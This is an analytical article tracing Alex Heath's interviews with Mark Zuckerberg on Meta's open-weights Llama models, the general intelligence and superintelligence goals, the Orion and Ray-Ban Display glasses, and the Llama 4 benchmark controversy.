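# Alex Heath's interviews with Mark Zuckerberg on AI glasses, Llama and superintelligence

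## Early 2024: general intelligence and open Llama models

Alex Heath is a technology journalist who has interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, at least once a year since 2022. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and makes headsets and smart glasses. Heath was deputy editor of The Verge, a technology news site, until September 2025, when he left to start his own newsletter, Sources. The interviews usually take place in September, around Connect, the conference where Meta shows its new hardware. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, called them "an annual tradition" when he introduced the site's *Mark Zuckerberg on Threads, the future of AI, and Quest 3* (2023). Two other conversations, in January and April 2024, were mostly about AI models.

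Zuckerberg's opinions matter more at Meta than a chief executive's usually do, because shareholders cannot outvote him. His shares carry extra votes, which give him about 61% of the total according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), and 60% according to a shareholder proposal in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). When his executives disagreed in 2023 over whether to publish Llama 2, Meta's language model, he listened to both sides and made the decision himself.

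Meta published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, study it and train it further. They can also train away its safeguards, and Meta cannot recall the copies. The weights do not reveal the training data, which Meta kept private for Llama 2. The model's licence also restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", but the Open Source Initiative objects to that usage, and "open weights" is more exact.

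### The January interview

On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta would try to build general intelligence. The Verge published Heath's interview with him, *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*, the same day. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had long pursued it, but Meta had not. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, recalled that Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed the idea as "technobabble".

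Zuckerberg explained the change by telling Heath that Meta would have to "build for general intelligence" to make the products it wanted. His example was coding, which some at Meta had considered unimportant because few people would ask an assistant in WhatsApp programming questions. He had come to think that learning to code gives a model a better grasp of logic and of how knowledge is structured, which helps it with everything else. On this reasoning, a company that trains only the skills its users ask for would end up with a worse assistant. This is a fair argument for training on a broad mix of skills, but a weaker one for building human-level intelligence, which a good WhatsApp assistant may not need.

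Zuckerberg would not define AGI, saying, "I don't have a one-sentence, pithy definition." He said people could quibble over whether it meant human-level intelligence or something beyond, but he cared most about breadth, including the ability to reason and to have intuition. He gave no date and expected AGI to arrive gradually, without a threshold that would "feel that profound". Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* pointed out that without a definition, nobody can test whether Meta has succeeded, though the same was true of its rivals. In Davos that same week, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience that the field was "nowhere near human level intelligence" and that he would be happy to see something as smart as a cat by the end of his career.

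Zuckerberg was much more exact about chips, saying that Meta would own more than 340,000 of Nvidia's H100s, then the standard processor for training large models, by the end of 2024. Including its older and other chips, Meta would have almost 600,000. Kahn, working from the Instagram video, gave the larger figure as 600,000 "H100 equivalents", which measures computing power rather than the number of chips. Zuckerberg thought this might be more capacity than any other single company had. Outside estimates partly supported him, putting Meta's 2023 deliveries at 150,000 H100s, level with Microsoft's and at least three times anyone else's. But those estimates cover only Nvidia's chips, and Google mostly uses processors of its own design. Kahn also pointed out that Meta, unlike Google and Microsoft, has no cloud customers to share its H100s with.

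Meta's stockpile of chips was partly luck. In April, Heath asked Zuckerberg whether he had seen the AI boom coming when he placed the order in 2022, and Zuckerberg said he wished he could claim more foresight. Meta had run short of chips while building the recommendation system for Reels, its short-video feature. To avoid another shortage, he ordered enough for a second service the size of Reels without knowing what it would be.

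Zuckerberg said he announced the goal publicly because many of the top researchers prefer "the more ambitious problems", and it was important to tell them that Meta was working on one. Heath reported that pay packages for people with the right experience could exceed $1 million a year, and that chief executives were personally courting recruits. Meta was moving FAIR, its long-standing research group, into the same part of the company as the team that built AI products. Kahn interpreted the chip figures as a way to recruit too, since researchers go where the computing power is.

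Zuckerberg may have been sincere about AGI, but this helps explain why a goal with no definition and no date was good enough for the purpose. By the middle of the year he was making fun of rivals for "creating God", which the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought contradicted what Zuckerberg had told Heath. The two positions are barely compatible, since a company can want a very general underlying model and still reject the idea of one assistant that serves everybody.

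### The argument for openness

Heath also asked who would control AGI if somebody built it. OpenAI had nearly collapsed two months earlier in a fight over its leadership, and at Meta, Zuckerberg would clearly be in control. He answered by pointing to Llama and Meta's policy of giving it away.

Zuckerberg argued that when someone builds something really valuable, "it ends up getting very concentrated". As evidence, he said that several AI companies used to publish their work and talk about releasing everything, but stopped sharing once they realised what they had. He named no one, but Heath took him to be contrasting Meta with OpenAI. Zuckerberg's remedy was to make the technology more open, which he said deals with "a large class of issues" that come from unequal access to opportunity and value.

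Zuckerberg questioned his rivals' motives for citing safety, the usual reason for keeping models closed. He said the companies that started with the biggest leads were often the ones calling loudest for guardrails on how everyone else builds AI. Some were no doubt sincere, he said, but it was remarkable "how much it lines up with the strategy". He added that the models in use so far had not caused any catastrophe.

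This reply to the safety case is the weakest part of the argument. A warning can suit a company's strategy and still be correct, and the fact that the models of 2023 were harmless is poor evidence that much stronger ones will be. Meta's position is also open to the suspicion of self-interest. Industry analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review noted that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, has no cloud business where it can offer its models cheaply. Releasing a free model that other companies' clouds will host is therefore very much in its interest.

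The claim that openness spreads power has held up better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with distributing power and making safety research easier. It also puts them only several months behind the best closed models, so access to them is valuable. It treats openness as a choice to make model by model, because some models could enable acute misuse if their weights were public, while others could concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the benefits depend on how much the developer shares. Llama came without its training data, so it offers fewer of these benefits than Zuckerberg's phrase "open source" suggests.

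Open release also gives everyone access, including people Meta would not choose. Goldman cites a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and is now a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he objected to releasing "ever more powerful versions", not to open models as such.

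In the January article, Heath objected that Zuckerberg's plan would still concentrate power, "just in a different shape". Meta already had more users than almost any other company, and AI features could keep them on its platforms longer. If outside developers everywhere adopted Llama as their standard, giving the model away would increase Meta's influence over the field. The article includes no response from Zuckerberg to this objection.

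A remark Zuckerberg made in April strengthens the objection. When Heath asked whether Meta might run out of training data, Zuckerberg said that a large initial stock of data mattered less to him than "feedback loops", in which many people use the assistant and Meta improves it based on how they use it. He expected these loops to set Meta apart over time. Someone who downloads Llama gets access to neither this feedback nor the 600,000 chips.

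Zuckerberg wrote in the caption to his video, which VentureBeat quoted, that the long-term vision was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". He was more guarded with Heath about whether Meta would release AGI, saying it would "generally want to lean towards open source" as long as that made sense and was safe and responsible. He did not want to be "locked into" a course merely because he had once promised it.

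The answer sets two conditions, safety and "as long as it makes sense." The second could cover commercial reasons, and Zuckerberg alone would judge whether either still held. The caveat is also hard to reconcile with his own argument. If a few people or companies tend to control valuable AI, the danger is greatest with the most valuable AI, about which he declined to promise anything.

### The April call on Llama 3

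Zuckerberg called Heath again in April, when Meta was launching Llama 3. *Meta's battle with ChatGPT begins now* reported that Meta was releasing two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (roughly, the adjustable numbers in a model). A third, with more than 400 billion, was still in training. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest Llama 3 was being trained on over 15 trillion. Meta was also adding its assistant, Meta AI, to the search boxes of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

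In The Verge's *Q&A*, the fuller transcript, Heath pressed Zuckerberg on the commercial condition. Zuckerberg had just said that Meta no longer aimed merely to beat other open models and wanted "to be the leading AI in the world". Heath asked whether he might then close a model if winning required it. Zuckerberg did not address the part about winning. He said Meta leaned toward releasing everything but, as a matter of process, could not decide to release a particular model until that model had finished training and gone through the company's safety checks.

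This procedure is sensible because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but Zuckerberg did not say what result would lead Meta to hold a model back. He thought nothing that Meta or anyone else would be working on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risks, meaning risks to humanity as a whole, so he believed Meta would be able to release the large model. He made no claim about models beyond that year. Meta released the large model in July.

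The exception he had in mind was more ordinary. Meta might not release every modality, meaning each kind of material a model handles, such as text, images or sound. He wondered whether releasing image generation would be "a net positive thing to do" in an election year. So in 2024, the prospect of fake pictures during a campaign was enough for Zuckerberg to consider keeping a model closed, even if it didn't threaten humanity.

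Heath then asked whether a big step forward with GPT-5, the model OpenAI was expected to release next, would reset the race. Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's speed. GPT-4 was already out when Llama 2 appeared, and he said Meta had substantially closed the gap since then. With Llama 3, he said, Meta aimed to offer the most intelligent assistant that people could use for free, not to get far ahead of the field. With Llama 4, Meta would start to do things that were "probably ahead of where everyone else is".

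He expected the trend to continue after its cause no longer applied. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, but once it catches up it has to find its own. Llama 4 did not take the lead. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* records that by September 2025 Zuckerberg was telling Heath that Meta had not been on the path it needed.

### The July 2024 letter

In July 2024, as Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", the firmest written version of his position. In January he had said Meta would "lean towards" openness, but in the letter he called it "necessary for a positive AI future", a passage Fortune (2025) later quoted. He also repeated his argument about concentration, saying that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a small number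 of companies. He cited as a precedent Linux, the free operating system that broke the dominance of proprietary ones, and told investors that month that open AI was starting to become the industry standard in the same way.

Zuckerberg was also frank about what Meta stood to gain, and Goldman quotes two reasons from his letter. The first is that Meta must never depend on "a competitor's closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build". This concern goes back to Meta's long quarrel with Apple and Google, whose app stores set the terms on which its apps reach people's phones. The second is that releasing Llama does not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, still found the policy "hard to justify" on economic grounds alone, in a year when Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion.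 Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought the logic was that no rival can build a monopoly on the basic technology if it is free.

Reasons like these make the policy more believable than a claim of generosity would, but they also make it depend on Meta's circumstances. Meta was well behind when it released Llama 2, and LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, argued internally that an open model would improve faster and help the company catch up. Zuckerberg was now predicting that Meta would soon be in front, where it would need that help less and have more to lose by sharing.

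## September 2024: the Orion glasses and an AI for every business

Heath interviewed Zuckerberg again at Connect. Much of the interview was about politics and teenagers' mental health, and most of the rest was about glasses and how AI would change Meta's apps. The Verge's edited transcript, *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone*, mentions Llama only in passing, although Zuckerberg had published his letter on open source two months earlier. Neither man discussed which models Meta should publish or what dangers much stronger AI might bring.

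Heath and Zuckerberg had just come from a demonstration of Orion, Meta's prototype augmented reality (AR) glasses, which place digital images in the wearer's view of the real world.

### How Orion works

Orion has three parts: the glasses, a wristband, and a "puck", a wireless computer that looks like a large battery pack for a phone. Heath described how they work together in *Meta's big tease*. Tiny projectors in the frame send light into the lenses. Structures in each lens, called waveguides, carry the light across it and release it toward the eye, so the image appears over the wearer's view of the room.

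The width of that image depends on the lens material. A material with a higher refractive index bends light more sharply, so a single lens can carry light at a wider range of angles (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Orion*). Optical glass has an index of at most about 1.9. Meta used silicon carbide, which has an index of about 2.6 to 2.7, and got a diagonal field of view of roughly 70 degrees. Heath had never tried AR glasses with a wider field of view, and he had to get quite close to virtual objects before their edges began to disappear.

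Seven cameras in the frame track the wearer's eyes, hands and surroundings. This tracking lets Orion keep a virtual window in one spot, so the wearer can walk away and find it there later. According to Meta's announcement, *Orion*, the glasses do this tracking themselves, while the puck runs the apps and does much of the other computing. Moving that work to the puck helped Meta keep the glasses to 98 grams, heavier than an ordinary pair but much lighter than a headset. The glasses stop working about 12 feet from the puck, and the battery lasts around two hours.

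The wristband uses electromyography, in which sensors pick up electrical signals in the forearm muscles. A processor in the band turns those signals into commands. The wearer looks at an item and pinches finger and thumb together to select it. Since the cameras do not need a view of the hand, Heath could pinch with his hand in his jacket pocket. He thought the band felt more polished than the glasses. Meta has sold a version of it with its display glasses since 2025.

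Heath played a 3D version of Pong against Zuckerberg, made a video call, and had Meta AI label the ingredients on a table and write a smoothie recipe. Employees guided most of the demonstration, and computers beside the room could trigger parts of it, but he strayed from their instructions enough to convince himself that it was not simulated. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried Orion separately. In *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024), he called the resolution low but good enough, because the wearer sees the real world directly rather than through video, as in a headset. He also said that for the first time he could imagine not carrying a smartphone.

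These trials are good evidence that the display and the wristband work, but they provide little evidence about whether people would want to wear such glasses all day. The two-hour battery would not have allowed all-day wear.

### Why Meta never sold it

Orion left Meta's research division in 2018, and Meta planned to be shipping it as a product, in the low tens of thousands of pairs, by 2024. Zuckerberg shelved the release in 2022, when Meta was cutting costs across the company. The Verge reported at the time that executives also thought the display was not bright enough for consumers.

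The main obstacle was Orion's manufacturing cost of about $10,000 a pair, most of it for the silicon carbide lenses. Meta had expected the material to become cheaper as other industries adopted it, but that did not happen in time. "You can't imagine how horrible the yields are," Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Heath, meaning that a large share of the lenses were unusable. Meta made about 1,000 pairs for its own developers and demonstrations.

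When Heath asked whether Orion had cost more than $5 billion to develop over ten years, Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, probably." Investors had long complained about spending at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, and Heath thought this was one reason Meta showed a device that nobody could buy. Meta's announcement put the project's chances at under 10%, but Zuckerberg told Heath that the team had estimated them at 50-50.

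Zuckerberg wanted the consumer version to be smaller, brighter, sharper and much cheaper, and said Meta had "a line of sight to all those things". Other executives told Heath it would cost about as much as a phone or a laptop. It would not have Orion's silicon carbide lenses and would have a narrower field of view. Bosworth expected such glasses before 2030, according to Road to VR's *Meta Expects Orion-like AR Glasses to Launch Before 2030*.

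Two years later Meta still had no full AR glasses on sale. Rijo cites a report that Orion's successor, code-named Artemis, could reach consumers in 2027 at the earliest. Zuckerberg had told Heath that Meta was further along than anyone else he knew of, but its rival Snap began taking orders in September 2026 for AR glasses with a claimed 51-degree field of view. This suggests that being ahead with a prototype mattered less than he implied, though he may still have been right about the technology, since Orion's field of view is wider.

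### The case for glasses

Heath asked Zuckerberg what he had wanted when the project began. Zuckerberg said Facebook grew up on the web at about the same time as the smartphone, and by the time the company was secure, between 2012 and 2014, it was too late to shape the new platform. He decided to prepare for the next one. Missing the chance to shape smartphones left Meta dependent on Apple's and Google's app stores, and Heath adds in his feature that a privacy prompt on the iPhone hurt Meta's advertising business for a time.

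Zuckerberg gave two reasons why people outside Meta would want a new platform. Glasses can show holograms, his word for digital images that seem to be in the room, such as a workstation in a coffee shop or a sister who lives across the country. He also called glasses "the ideal device for AI", because an assistant can receive what the wearer sees and hears, then answer quietly in their ear or on the lens without distracting them from their surroundings.

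Zuckerberg said he had expected holograms to be possible before useful AI. He called it "an interesting twist of fate" that the AI came first, while holograms were still too expensive to mass-produce.

The admission matters because the AI half of Zuckerberg's case does not depend on Orion. According to Meta's announcement, Orion ran the same Llama model as the Ray-Ban Meta, camera glasses that Meta already sold from $300. Those glasses had no display, but they could already translate a menu or remind the wearer about something they had looked at. Orion could add labels and floating instructions, which are helpful for a recipe but hardly essential to an assistant that can talk.

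One to two billion people wear glasses every day, and Zuckerberg expected all of them to move to smart glasses "pretty quickly" over the next decade, as people had moved from older phones to smartphones. He thought others would follow once the glasses became useful enough.

People who already wear glasses are used to having something on their face, which removes one obstacle, but their number is not evidence that they want a computer there. Smart glasses cost more than many ordinary pairs and need charging, and people who need glasses to see cannot easily take them off when the battery runs out.

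Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta were better evidence. Zuckerberg said Meta had expected the glasses to sell three to five times as many units as the first version and had "dramatically underestimated" demand. He would not give a number when Heath asked, and said Meta itself could not yet tell how large demand was because the glasses had sold out. By his account the product was doing well, but this was not enough to estimate how many of the one to two billion people were likely to buy a pair.

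### A range of glasses, and the phone left at home

Meta began selling camera glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the company that owns Ray-Ban, because it could not yet make affordable holographic ones. Zuckerberg at first saw them as a step toward the full device. By September 2024 he had changed his mind and believed that several kinds would last:

| Kind | What Zuckerberg said it was for | Main limit |
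|---|---|---|
| No display, from $300 | Talking to Meta AI, taking pictures, audio | Nothing to look at |
| Small display, 20 to 30 degrees | Messages, directions, answers from AI | Too narrow for shared games or full holograms |
| Full AR, about 70 degrees in Orion | Holograms of people, large virtual screens | Price and bulk |
| Headset | Full immersion, long work at a desk | Not shaped like glasses |

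Zuckerberg reasoned that each added piece of technology makes glasses more expensive and harder to keep small. Even after full AR becomes affordable, a pair without a display can therefore be lighter and cheaper, and some people will prefer it. He thought this mattered because the computer in the glasses is idle for most of the day, so the glasses have to be worth wearing when it isn't in use. He valued EssilorLuxottica's knowledge of lenses, materials and fashion for the same reason. He predicted that EssilorLuxottica would become a major technology company and could do for Italy what Samsung had done for South Korea in phones.

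Zuckerberg's revised view has held up fairly well. The display glasses that Meta has sold since 2025 have a field of view of about 20 degrees, at the bottom of his range, and only in one eye. He was less accurate in predicting that headsets would not be made in the shape of glasses. *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* (Horaczek, 2026) describes a virtual reality device planned for 2027 that weighs about 100 grams because Meta has moved the processor and battery into a puck, much as it did with Orion.

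Zuckerberg still called Orion the "quintessential" version of the next major computing platform, one that billions of people would use. He forecast that people would "wake up one day 10 years from now" and not need to bring their phone with them. He expected them to keep their phones but leave them in a pocket or bag more of the time, and eventually at home some of the time. This was a milder prediction than The Verge's headline about glasses replacing the phone. He compared the change to the early 2010s, when he would take out his phone while sitting in front of his computer but still kept the computer.

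Those qualifications make the forecast more believable but harder to test, since some people already leave their phones at home some of the time. The more definite prediction is that glasses will become "the main way we do computing", and nothing on sale in 2024 came close to that. Zuckerberg conceded that early uses such as reminders and voice control also work on a phone. He thought the difference would come from AI that people could ask to do things and trust to do them. Orion does not need a phone, but its wearer still has to carry the puck. Zuckerberg hoped that a device on the wrist might one day power the glasses instead.

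He also expected AI to make phones more exciting and said Apple and Google could do things with it on their phones "that, as an app developer, we can't". This is a good reason for Meta to want its own device, but it also counts against his forecast, because the companies that control phones can use AI to keep people using them.

### Many agents instead of one assistant

Zuckerberg's team had told Heath that Meta would soon test AI-generated pictures in people's feeds, and Heath asked how much of this material there would be. In his answer, Zuckerberg described what he called a big difference between Meta and most other AI companies. He said Meta AI was the equivalent of the single assistant that Google or OpenAI was building, but it was "not really the main thing that we're doing". He expected a great number of AI agents, each belonging to somebody.

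Hundreds of millions of small businesses would each have an AI agent to make sales and answer customers, just as they have a website and an email address. Creators would have agents to reply to the messages they have no time for, and other people would make stranger ones for fun. Zuckerberg also wanted the agents to have their own profiles and publish posts unprompted. People would be able to follow them and comment.

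This vision treats AI as a new kind of account on a social network, which suits Meta better than any of its rivals. Businesses already use its apps to reach customers, and agents would give them another reason to stay. The idea only partly fits Zuckerberg's complaint that valuable AI tends to end up in few hands. A bakery would decide what its agent offers, but Meta would still run the network where customers find it and decide whose posts they see. Zuckerberg said the agents would operate on Meta's networks "and beyond", but didn't explain how much would happen elsewhere. He also didn't say what customers should expect from an agent whose job is partly to sell.

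### AI posts and human company

Zuckerberg called posts made by Meta AI "the next logical jump". Feeds first showed posts from friends, then from creators people chose to follow, then from strangers whose posts an algorithm expected them to like. A system that can choose a stranger's video for someone could also make a picture for them. He said a major new format had come along every three to five years, from text and photos to short videos, and that most of the next ones would probably involve AI. He did not know how much of the feed AI-made posts would take up.

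"I'm still wrestling with why people want this," Heath said. Zuckerberg replied that the big change had already happened, because people now talk to their friends mainly in private messages and groups, and use the feed to find things to send them. He said Meta had been slow to compete with TikTok because it did not see this early enough. By that reasoning, an AI-made picture can start a conversation as well as a stranger's video can.

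This is a plausible description of how people use feeds, but it overlooks that in each earlier step a person had made the post, and somebody who liked it could write to them or follow their work. The history of formats also doesn't answer Heath's question, because people's acceptance of new kinds of posts in the past doesn't show that they want this kind.

Heath asked whether talking to AIs would make people less likely to talk to each other. Zuckerberg said most people have far fewer friends than they would like. He suggested that the average person might want ten, while the average American "feels like they have fewer than three real close friends". He guessed that AI would not take away from those friendships, and expected it to give people more support and more reasons to get in touch.

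Surveys do not support the figure. Pew Research Center (2023) asked 5,057 American adults how many close friends they had, not counting family. Only 29% had fewer than three, and the median was four. Zuckerberg repeated the claim on another podcast in 2025, this time saying that people want about 15 friends. 404 Media looked for a source but found none that matched. The closest was a survey of men, conducted for an online therapy company, that found they had an average of three close friends.

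His broader point has more support. *Men, Women and Social Connections* (Goddard and Parker, 2025) reports on a Pew survey from the same month as the interview, in which 18% of respondents said they had no close friends and 16% said they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time. The 18% is more than twice the share Pew had found a year earlier, but the difference is not good evidence of a collapse in friendship, because such counts depend heavily on how a survey asks the question. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found in late 2025 that adults reported having fewer close friends than five years before and seeing them less in person.

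*The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and Holmstrom, 2024) is more awkward for Zuckerberg's argument. It found that over 75% of the Americans surveyed were satisfied with the number of friends they had, but more than 40% wished they were closer to them. If people lack closeness to their friends, adding AI companions does not supply it. Holograms of distant relatives might help, but they depended on glasses that Meta could not yet sell.

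Even a correct figure would not have answered Heath's question. People with few friends might gain the most from an AI that encourages them to contact others, or they might be the most likely to settle for the AI instead of friends. None of these surveys tested Zuckerberg's guess.

### Training data, Europe and mixed reality

Heath said he understood why creators were frustrated that companies trained models on their work without payment or consent, and asked whether Zuckerberg sympathised. Zuckerberg called the issue important and said society would have to debate fair use again, referring to the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But he thought individual creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content".

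Zuckerberg compared this to news. When publishers demanded payment and threatened to withdraw their articles, Meta was willing to let them go because its users were asking for less news anyway. He expected AI to work similarly, and Meta to pay for content that proved very valuable and do without the rest. He said that if creators demanded that Meta not use their work, "then we just wouldn't use their content", and that this would not change the result much.

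Heath accepted the point about value as fair, and for one creator it probably is, since removing one person's words from the trillions used in training would hardly change a model. But creators' work is valuable collectively, because there would be no model without it. Zuckerberg's test, in which each side finds out what the content is worth by walking away, favours Meta as long as creators must walk away individually. The test also works poorly after training, because a publisher can take an article off Facebook but will find it much harder to remove the article's influence on a finished model.

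Consent was also part of the dispute in Europe, where Meta was not offering Meta AI or its newest Llama models. Heath asked what would have to change. Zuckerberg said that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, was supposed to let a company deal with one regulator, in the country of its European headquarters, which would interpret the rules for the whole union. He found Meta's regulator tough but predictable. But he said authorities in other countries had begun to intervene, so dozens of regulators could now ask about the same thing. Whether to go back to a single regulator was "for them to sort out". His complaint about procedure is reasonable, but it doesn't address the regulators' question of whether Meta needed people's permission to train on their data.

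In his last question, Heath asked which lessons from social media Meta would apply to glasses that change what people see. Zuckerberg predicted a world that might be 60% physical and 40% digital, with the two blended. He wondered whether a digital object placed in a real street should fall under the country's laws or count as coming from "a different world". He thought countries would answer differently and that Meta would not be right about everything.

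He named no rule that Meta would follow in the meantime. His question about jurisdiction concerned only what the wearer sees. The glasses Meta was already selling had cameras, but the interview did not discuss the people in front of them, who were at the centre of a privacy dispute by 2026.

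## September 2025: display glasses, a new lab and personal superintelligence

In the year between Heath's second and third interviews at Connect, Meta released Llama 4. Zuckerberg had expected the model to put the company ahead, but it disappointed so many people that he reorganised all of Meta's AI work within three months.

### Llama 4 and the reset

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but needs little computation for its size. It uses only 17 billion parameters on each token, because it sends the token to a few of its 128 "experts", which are separate parts of the network. Ahmed Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, called Maverick the best model in its class in a launch post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model still in training.

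Al-Dahle's evidence included a score of 1417 on LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. What he called "an experimental chat version" earned the score, and developers could not download it. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, called the comparison "sneaky", according to VentureBeat. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also quoted, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to win votes. LMArena then tested the Maverick that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

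In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the response to Llama 4 "by far the most negative reaction I have seen to a model release." He decided to stop trusting Meta's claims about its models' abilities. Later that month, Zuckerberg defended Llama 4 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a model built for speed and low cost, and promised that a reasoning model would follow.

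LeCun gave a harsher account in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to start his own company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times, explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he added that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun is not a neutral witness, since he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. By his own account, he had also had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. But LMArena's statement confirms at least one case of what he described.

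On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published. The new organisation combined FAIR and the teams that built Meta's models and AI products with a small new lab to develop the next generation of models. Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, to lead the organisation. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, reported that Wang came as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale, and that some of Meta's scientists might resent a chief AI officer who was not a computer scientist. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research.

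The memo also named 11 researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, amid rumours of pay packages worth $100 million. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the hiring felt as if someone were "breaking into our home".

### The letter of July 2025

On 30 July, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that it was still unclear what people would use it for. He proposed giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows its user well and helps them pursue their own goals. He also repeated his forecast that glasses would become people's main computing devices.

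Zuckerberg contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine which outcome occurred.

The contrast is less clear than he made it sound. An AI that can pursue a person's goals can probably also do that person's job, and an employer could use it that way. As a historical example, Zuckerberg said that 90% of people were farmers 200 years ago and that technology had since freed most people for other pursuits. But former farmers could earn a living in the many kinds of work that machines could not yet do, and superintelligence might leave few of those.

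Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* criticized Zuckerberg for not defining superintelligence, explaining how Meta would build it or giving a reason to trust the company with it. On Meta's earnings call the same day, he described it to investors as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to VectorShift's transcript. This definition is more than he had offered Heath for AGI in 2024, but it includes no test for when Meta has succeeded. It also makes "now in sight" a very bold claim, because Meta's latest model had just disappointed its own developers.

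In the sentence of the letter that attracted the most attention, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, he had called open source necessary for a good future with AI. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose'*, Nolan (2025) read the new wording as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open release. Axios raised the same possibility in *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Engadget cited a CNBC report that Llama's troubles had already made Zuckerberg question the policy.

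On the earnings call, Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had changed much. According to the summary in Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms: Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*, he said Meta had always published some models and kept others private, and expected to go on sharing leading ones unless they were too big or posed security risks. The security exception resembles the caveats he gave Heath in 2024. The size exception is harder to reconcile with his record, because Meta had released a Llama 3 model with more than 400 billion parameters, far too large to run on an ordinary computer. The most capable models tend to be among the largest, so this exception could cover the ones that matter most.

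Heath's published extracts from the September interview don't mention open weights, so the call remains Zuckerberg's clearest statement on the subject that summer. Open weights matter to his promise to put superintelligence "in people's hands" because, if Meta keeps the weights, a personal superintelligence is a service on Meta's computers that Meta can change or withdraw. In that case, Heath's objection from January 2024, that Zuckerberg's plan would concentrate power in a different form, applies more strongly than it did to Llama.

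### The glasses Meta could sell

Heath's interview appeared on 18 September 2025, the day after Meta presented its new glasses at Connect. It was the first episode of Access, a podcast Heath hosts with Ellis Hamburger, and was titled *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*.

The first half was about the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which cost $800 and came with a wristband like Orion's. *I sat down with Mark Zuckerberg to try Meta's impressive new Ray-Ban* described a small display toward the side of the right lens that was sharp enough for text and bright enough for sunlight. People facing the wearer could not see it. The battery lasted up to six hours. The glasses could show messages, walking directions, the camera's view and answers from Meta AI. The live captions impressed Heath most. In a noisy room, he looked at someone several feet away and read their words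 as they spoke.

Wearers can write by moving a finger as if holding a small pencil, and the band turns the muscle signals into letters. Zuckerberg said he had reached about 30 words a minute and used the glasses mostly to text his executives. He expected the band to learn each person's habits until they could write without visible movement. Andrew Bosworth told Heath that Meta did not commit to selling the band until Orion showed how useful it was, and that handwriting was working years earlier than expected.

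This product fulfilled the middle part of Zuckerberg's 2024 forecast, a pair with a small display for messages, directions and AI. It also supported his argument that glasses suit an AI assistant, since the wearer can read an answer privately instead of listening to it. It did not fulfil the forecast about holograms. Zuckerberg told another interviewer that week, Rowan Cheung, that the glasses were "not putting 3D objects in the world", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Wearers also still needed to carry their phones, because the glasses' software depended on them. Bosworth estimated that the glasses handled five or six of the ten main reasons people take out their phones.

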